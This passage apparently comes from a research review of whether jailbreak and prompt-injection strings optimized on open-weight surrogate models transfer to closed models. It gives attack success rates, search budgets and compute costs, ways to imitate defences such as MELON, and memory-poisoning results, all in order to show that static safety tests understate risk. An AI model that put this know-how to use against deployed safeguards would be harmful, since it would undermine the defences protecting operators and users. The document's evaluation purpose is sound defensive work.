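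Overfitting also doesn't explain why the choice of surrogate matters so much. In Du and colleagues' comparison, direct attacks on the undefended surrogates succeeded on 81% of requests for Vicuna, 89% for Qwen2.5 and 38% for Llama 3, yet the strings optimized on Llama 3 transferred best to most of the targets. This result fits the idea that a resistant surrogate forces the optimizer to find deeper weaknesses, much as Dziemian and colleagues suggested for attacks that people wrote. Wu and colleagues' grid doesn't support this as a general rule, though. The Llama 2 models were the hardest targets for prompts optimized on other models, but prompts optimized on Llama 2 transferred slightly less well to the newer models than those models' own prompts did to one another. Meade and colleagues also found almost no strings that transferred from preference-trained models, partly because GCG could hardly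 break those models directly.

### When one model can stand in for another

All of these explanations depend on the surrogate and the target responding to text in similar ways. An optimizer chooses tokens based on how changing them affects the output. It is easy to check whether two models give similar answers, but even models that do could respond differently to those changes.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examined whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. They did not test attacks. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families short passages, each with a yes-or-no question. They recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. They measured agreement between two models as r², the share of the variation in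 one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

| What the researchers compared | Median r² over all pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Preference for yes or no | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a single word | 0.168 |

The first two figures were 0.669 and 0.404 between open and closed models. Chlenski and colleagues summarize the gap by saying that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons.

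The paper qualifies that summary by noting that two competent models will both favour "yes" when the right answer is yes, which alone produces a high r². Among passages whose correct answer was yes, agreement on the preference fell to 0.498, compared with 0.428 for the effect of deletions. Among those whose answer was no, the order reversed slightly, at 0.407 and 0.429. So the models' answers matched less closely than they first appeared to, and the weak agreement was not limited to the effects of deletions. Even with this qualification, similar answers are poor evidence that two models respond similarly to changes in the text.

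The single-word figure is the most relevant to GCG, which swaps one token at a time. If two models respond so differently to losing a word, there is little reason to expect a swap chosen for its effect on the surrogate to have the same effect on the target, and even less to expect it of hundreds of swaps. But this is an inference from a reading test, and it may not hold for attacks. Deleting an ordinary word often changes very little, so some of the disagreement may be noise. An optimizer also looks for swaps with unusually large effects, and models might agree more on those.

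Chlenski and colleagues also examined the open models' activations. Deleting a sentence changed the final activations by a similar amount in different models (r² of 0.843), but the change's alignment with the direction that separates "yes" from "no" was much less similar (r² of 0.201). This matters for the refusal direction because a string that greatly changes one model's activations may change another's by a similar amount, but the attack will fail unless the string also moves the second model away from refusing.

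Attention patterns matched even better, with a median of 0.904, but they barely predicted which sentences affected the answer, in the same model or in another (0.005 or less). Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the information that the string contributed as well as the attention it received, and their interventions showed that this contribution mattered. So even if a string captured similar attention in two models, that alone would not show that it works the same way in both.

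How well one model stands in for another also varies from case to case. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to guess which sentence had influenced GPT-4o most. In the third of passages where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other passages, it was right 47% of the time. Two models may respond alike to a clear reason but differently to a collection of weak cues. If that holds for attacks, a plain-English argument would be more likely to transfer than a string of gibberish, but only to a model that the argument can persuade.

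Chlenski and colleagues couldn't determine which open model best resembles the Claude and GPT-5 families, the closed models that resisted transfer most. Their method needs the probabilities of the possible answers, which aren't available for those models.

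## Whether transfer makes an outside attacker adaptive

An attacker who can't tell which open model best resembles a closed one can still download several and attack them all. This matters for safety testing because many developers test a model by running a fixed list of known attack texts against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call such tests static and argue that a defence should instead be tested against adaptive attackers, who spend considerable resources changing their strategy to counter that particular defence. If transfer makes anyone with a downloaded model into such an attacker, a good score on a static test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

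### Degrees of adaptivity

Nasr and colleagues describe an attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes texts, scores them, selects the most promising and updates the method for the next round. How adaptive an outside attacker is depends on how much of this loop involves the real target.

| Approach | What the attacker does | What the attack responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends published strings as they are | Nothing |
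| Imitation | Computes new strings on a surrogate fitted with a copy of the defence | The attacker's guess about the defence |
| Selection | Tries a batch of finished strings on the target and keeps those that work | The real defence, but only by choosing |
| Direct search | Uses each of the target's replies to write the next attempt | The real defence |

Suppose the online shop's system prompt forbids promising refunds, and a filter blocks any reply containing the word "refund". In an imitation attack, the attacker writes a similar prompt, puts a similar filter around an open model, and optimizes strings until one gets past both. If the real filter blocks promises of money in any wording, the attacker has defeated a defence that the shop doesn't have. With selection, the attacker would learn that the strings fail, but not how to fix them. Only direct search lets the attacker notice that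 a reply came close and improve the string that produced it.

### The case for white-box power

The argument that transfer makes static tests misleading goes like this. A developer tests a product against a list of old strings and almost none work. But an outsider isn't limited to the list. They can compute new strings with full access to an open model's weights, so in effect they have white-box power over the closed one, and the static test understates the risk. This requires five things to be true:

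1. The attacker can attack the surrogate freely.
2. The surrogate resembles the target where it matters.
3. The attacker can imitate the defence.
4. Enough strings carry over.
5. The attacker can tell which ones did.

The claim about free access is the best supported. With its usual settings, GCG tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total for one short string. A provider would probably notice that many queries, but nobody monitors a model on the attacker's own machine. The search also takes a modest amount of computing time. Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on one data-centre GPU to optimize a string for a single task, and about 22 hours for a universal one.

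Free access to a model doesn't guarantee success: Tan and colleagues' GCG attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 4.0% of the time. But their search was small, with 200 steps of 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the usual total, and it still succeeded on 12.3% of harmful coding requests. Better optimizers also help. Panfilov and colleagues had an AI agent develop new attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent practised on a single harmful request. On 40 other requests, about weapons of mass destruction, its best method got the model to classify 80% as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Getting a classifier to make one mistake is probably easier than getting a chat model to write a harmful answer, but attacking the surrogate is unlikely to be the attacker's main obstacle for long.

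The benefit of imitating the defence is harder to assess. Developers publish many of their defences, and some are simple to copy, such as repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the design of MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless one, and if the agent still makes the same tool call, MELON flags the call as injected. Their direct search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B without knowledge of the design, and in 95% with the MELON paper and code. Knowing the design helped, but the search succeeded in most scenarios without it by using the target's responses, which an attacker who imitates the defence on a surrogate doesn't see.

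Closed products may also have layers outsiders don't know about. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that GPT-5 often began to write a harmful answer before an external filter replaced it with a refusal. An attacker whose surrogate had no such filter would have counted those attempts as successes. A defence can also be trained into the weights, as Du and colleagues do, and an outsider can't reproduce it by adding text to a different model's prompt.

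### A perfect copy or a perfect prompt

A surrogate can differ from the target in the model itself or in the text around it, and these mismatches have very different consequences. Suppose Alice and Bob are both attacking the shop's assistant. Alice has an exact copy of the model but has never seen the system prompt. Bob has the exact system prompt but can only work on an unrelated model.

Alice can compute the correct loss for any prompt she tries. She can only be wrong about the wording of the shop's prompt, and she can reduce that error by optimizing over a larger set of plausible prompts. If she gets the assistant to reveal its prompt, she has complete white-box access. Bob knows exactly which sentence he has to overcome, but he computes his losses on the wrong model. More computation fits his string more closely to that model, which may even make it less likely to work on the shop's model.

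Hofer and colleagues tested their universal attacks on the same model with tasks they hadn't used in the search, which approximates Alice's position. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's texts lost very little of their success even in travel booking, a domain left out of the search, while GCG's strings lost more. On GPT-5, TAP's texts did at least as well on new combinations of tasks in familiar domains, but never succeeded in travel booking. Alice's strings should therefore work with an unknown prompt if she can guess roughly what kind of prompt it is. Hui and colleagues saw the same pattern in the system prompts they stole.

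Hofer and colleagues' transfer test matches Bob's position. They kept the agent's prompts and tools the same and changed only the model, and the strings almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A better surrogate might help Bob, but it isn't obvious how he would choose one. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answers often rely on different parts of the input.

The argument for white-box power applies to Alice, but someone attacking a closed model is usually in Bob's position or worse, with neither the model nor the prompt. The exception is when the shop builds its assistant on an open-weight model and the attacker works out which one. The attacker can then download an exact copy and doesn't need transfer between models, and a static test could badly understate the risk. For example, Nasr and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained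 to resist injections. They found that AgentDojo's standard injection template succeeded in 5% of scenarios, while their own direct search succeeded in 96%. Panfilov and colleagues, who used the weights, broke the model every time on a simpler task.

### Fifty strings at 2% each

A low transfer rate may not protect a product if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that an attacker has 50 strings and each has a 2% chance of working on the target. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

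1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%

If the strings all work or all fail together, because one property of the target determines the outcome, the chance that at least one works stays at 2%. There are many cases in between. With five independent groups of ten strings, where the strings in each group all work or all fail, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. So the same 2% rate can describe a serious threat or a minor one, depending on how closely the strings' outcomes are correlated.

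Zou and colleagues' 2023 results on GPT-4 allow a rough check of how much the strings' successes overlap. The better of their two Vicuna strings succeeded on 34.5% of requests, and the Vicuna and Guanaco string on 29.1%. If these two had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 54% of requests, but at least one of all four strings worked on only 46.9%. If the other strings had worked only where the best one did, the figure would have been 34.5%. The successes therefore overlapped more than they would have if independent, but not completely.

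Attacks on a newer model were also far from independent. Hofer and colleagues ran universal TAP directly on GPT-5 and made 24 attempts per test case, trying the result of each of four searches six times. At the average success rate of 4.7%, independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in 68% of cases. They report 30%, and only about 14% for texts written for a single task, which had almost the same average success rate. Some clustering is inevitable because six tries of the same text will have similar results and some tasks are harder than others. Strings from a single surrogate have even more in common than these texts, which came from direct search.

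Two features of transferred strings should make them fail together. A filter that rejects gibberish will reject nearly all GCG strings, however many the attacker has. Strings from an unsuitable source may also share whatever makes that source unsuitable. Rajput and Subramanyam found that AmpleGCG-Plus, a model trained to generate attack strings, was very sensitive on GPT-4o to which models its training strings came from. Even with 100 strings per request and added training material from Vicuna and Guanaco, it succeeded on only 22% of requests. (With equal and independent chances, a success rate of about 0.25% per string would be enough to produce that.)

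The hardest targets probably resemble the 2% case more than the 64% case. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, transferred GCG strings succeeded on 31.33% of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. More strings of the same kind seem unlikely to raise the GPT-5 rate much. This is partly a guess, because a rate near zero gives too few successes to measure how they cluster.

### Knowing which strings worked

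To benefit from 50 strings, the attacker has to find out which works. A customer who types strings into the shop's chat window can read the reply. An attacker who wants an agent to email them can wait for the email. But someone who plants a product review isn't part of the conversation, and usually learns nothing when the assistant ignores it. They could open their own account and ask about kettles until the assistant reads the review, although other customers' questions may lead to different results.

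Published experiments often give the attacker more information than this. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could read the whole conversation that preceded the injected text and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organizers therefore describe the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The need for feedback also weakens the argument as a whole. An attacker who can test 50 ready-made strings on the target can instead use those 50 queries to search directly, improving each attempt based on the last reply. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 58 queries in the scenarios where it broke GPT-5 Mini. So an attacker who can select among ready-made strings can usually also search directly, which responds to the defence far better.

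Transfer has a clearer advantage when the attacker gets only a few tries, or none, before the attack has to work. But such an attacker can't identify the best string, so the relevant figure is the average success rate of a single string, which is very low on the best-defended models.

### Open relatives of closed models

Transfer could become more powerful as open-weight models improve. If they trail the best closed models by only months, an attacker always has a surrogate that is nearly as capable.

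Models with similar ability don't necessarily have similar weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on Kimi K2 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its ability. A strong open model might be more useful to an attacker for writing attacks than as a stand-in for the target.

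An open model from the maker of a closed one seems more promising, since the company may have trained both in similar ways. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares its two open-weight models with o4-mini, a closed model. On known jailbreaks they perform about as well as o4-mini, but they are worse at following the system prompt when a user pushes against it:

| Score (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
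|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Not saying a phrase that the system prompt forbids | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |

If these scores are shares of tests passed, gpt-oss-120b revealed its system prompt about 24 times as often as o4-mini did. An attacker might therefore find many strings that exploit weaknesses in the open model that the closed one doesn't have. The open model looks like a worse surrogate for attacks on an operator's rules, such as the shop's refund rule, than for attacks on refusals. Even if two models had equal scores, they might fail on different inputs.

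*ContextualJailbreak* comes closest to directly testing whether attacks transfer better between models from the same company. Conversations optimized on an open-weight OpenAI model worked far more often on GPT-5 than on two Claude models. The shared developer could explain this, but so could GPT-5 being easier to break with that kind of conversation. A fair test would repeat the search on an equally capable open model from another company. The result also provides little evidence about GCG strings or operators' rules, because the attack used readable conversations aimed at harmful content.

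Two other studies used closed relatives as surrogates. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks on agents with long-term memory, where planted text takes effect in a later session. The researchers optimized prompts on GPT-5-mini and replayed them on GPT-5, with no defence in place. Success fell only from 80% to 70% on agents that look up stored text by relevance, but from 85% to 0% on agents using the Mem0 memory system. The researchers suggest that some memory systems require more precisely formatted injections, which the attacker has to tune on the target. Since both tests used the same two models, how well a related model works as a surrogate can depend heavily on the surrounding software.

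In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an AI agent optimized attacks on GPT-5.1. The agent's indirect injections succeeded on Gemini 3 Pro in 60.0% of cases, compared with 40.4% on GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4, both successors to GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro was also the only model tested that carried out openly malicious requests without any attack, so it was probably an easy target for attacks from any source. The target's robustness mattered more than its relation to GPT-5.1, though that relation may still have helped the attacks on the GPT models.

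### Searching on the target instead

An outsider who can search for attacks directly on the target model may not need transfer at all. The strongest case for this comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success.

Their search on AgentDojo used only text from the target. One language model wrote new injections, eight per round, with some earlier attempts and their results in view. Another scored each attempt from 1 to 10. A scenario counted as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked. The results on models without an added defence were as follows:

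| Model | Fixed template | Direct search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

(The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke.)

The fixed template is a handwritten injection, so the table shows how much a static test can miss, not how much better direct search is than transfer. Hofer and colleagues compared direct search with transfer on GPT-5, and direct search did better there too. Their success rates for direct search are far below 75%, partly because they measured single attempts, while Nasr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of hundreds of attempts worked.

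People did even better than the search. In a competition with over 500 entrants, at least one participant broke each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. The best single participant to attempt all 29 broke 75%.

These results also suggest that an outsider without white-box access to gradients may be at less of a disadvantage than the argument for transfer implies. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack on only one of the 12 defences. Against that defence, it succeeded 96% of the time and a method without gradients succeeded 98% of the time. They describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend methods that work with ordinary text.

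Transfer can still be useful when direct search is possible. Some of Nasr and colleagues' attacks relied on information that a real outsider might not get. When they attacked products with a separate filter, the search used the filter's verdict and confidence score, and participants in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. *Trojan Hippo Bench* replayed prompts from GPT-5-mini instead of running a full search on GPT-5, which its researchers considered too expensive. Direct search can also fail within a given number of tries, and a provider can close an account that keeps sending attacks. However, attackers can sometimes get extra feedback from a provider's other services, such as fine-tuning, which *Fun-tuning* (2025) used against Gemini models.

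Good evidence supports the conclusion that static tests understate the risk, but most of it comes from attacks by people and programs that could see how the target responded, rather than from transfer.

### What a fixed set of strings can certify

An attack that succeeds in a static test proves that the product has a weakness and shows where it is. A fixed set of transferred strings takes few resources to run, so a developer can repeat the test after every update to check that old weaknesses haven't come back. The results also give a rough idea of what an unskilled attacker could do with strings copied from public code.

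A score of zero proves much less. If a test uses 300 strings and none works, the true success rate for strings of that kind is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no successes in 300 independent tries only about 5% of the time. In general, zero successes in n independent tries puts the rate below roughly 3 ÷ n. But if the 300 strings belong to ten groups whose members succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten tries, and the limit rises to about 26%. Neither limit applies to strings from a different surrogate or optimizer, let alone to an attacker who searches on the product itself.

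A static test can't compare strong defences either. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini alone and with each of seven defences. The fixed template had a 0% success rate in all eight cases, while direct search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time. The 81% was against a filter called Protect AI, which was no better than having no defence. A developer who relied on the static score would not have found this out.

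Progress against one kind of attack may not extend to others. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes tests of whether a planted email can make the model send out a user's passport number. Gemini 2.0 models resisted some kinds of attack better than their predecessors, but TAP's success rate, already very high on Gemini 1.5 Flash, was 16.2% higher on Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google generates new attacks automatically because fixed collections don't cover the range of situations an agent may face.

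Publishing a test set also makes it less useful, since developers can train on it. Dziemian and colleagues kept most of their attack texts private. Panfilov and colleagues argue that every evaluation should, at minimum, use an AI agent that designs attacks for the particular defence.

A model's developer has little need for a surrogate because it has the weights and can attack the model directly. Transferred strings are more useful to the shop, which rents a closed model and can't compute gradients on it. But the shop can still write its own system prompt, send messages and read the replies, so it can search directly for attacks on its refund rule before a customer does.
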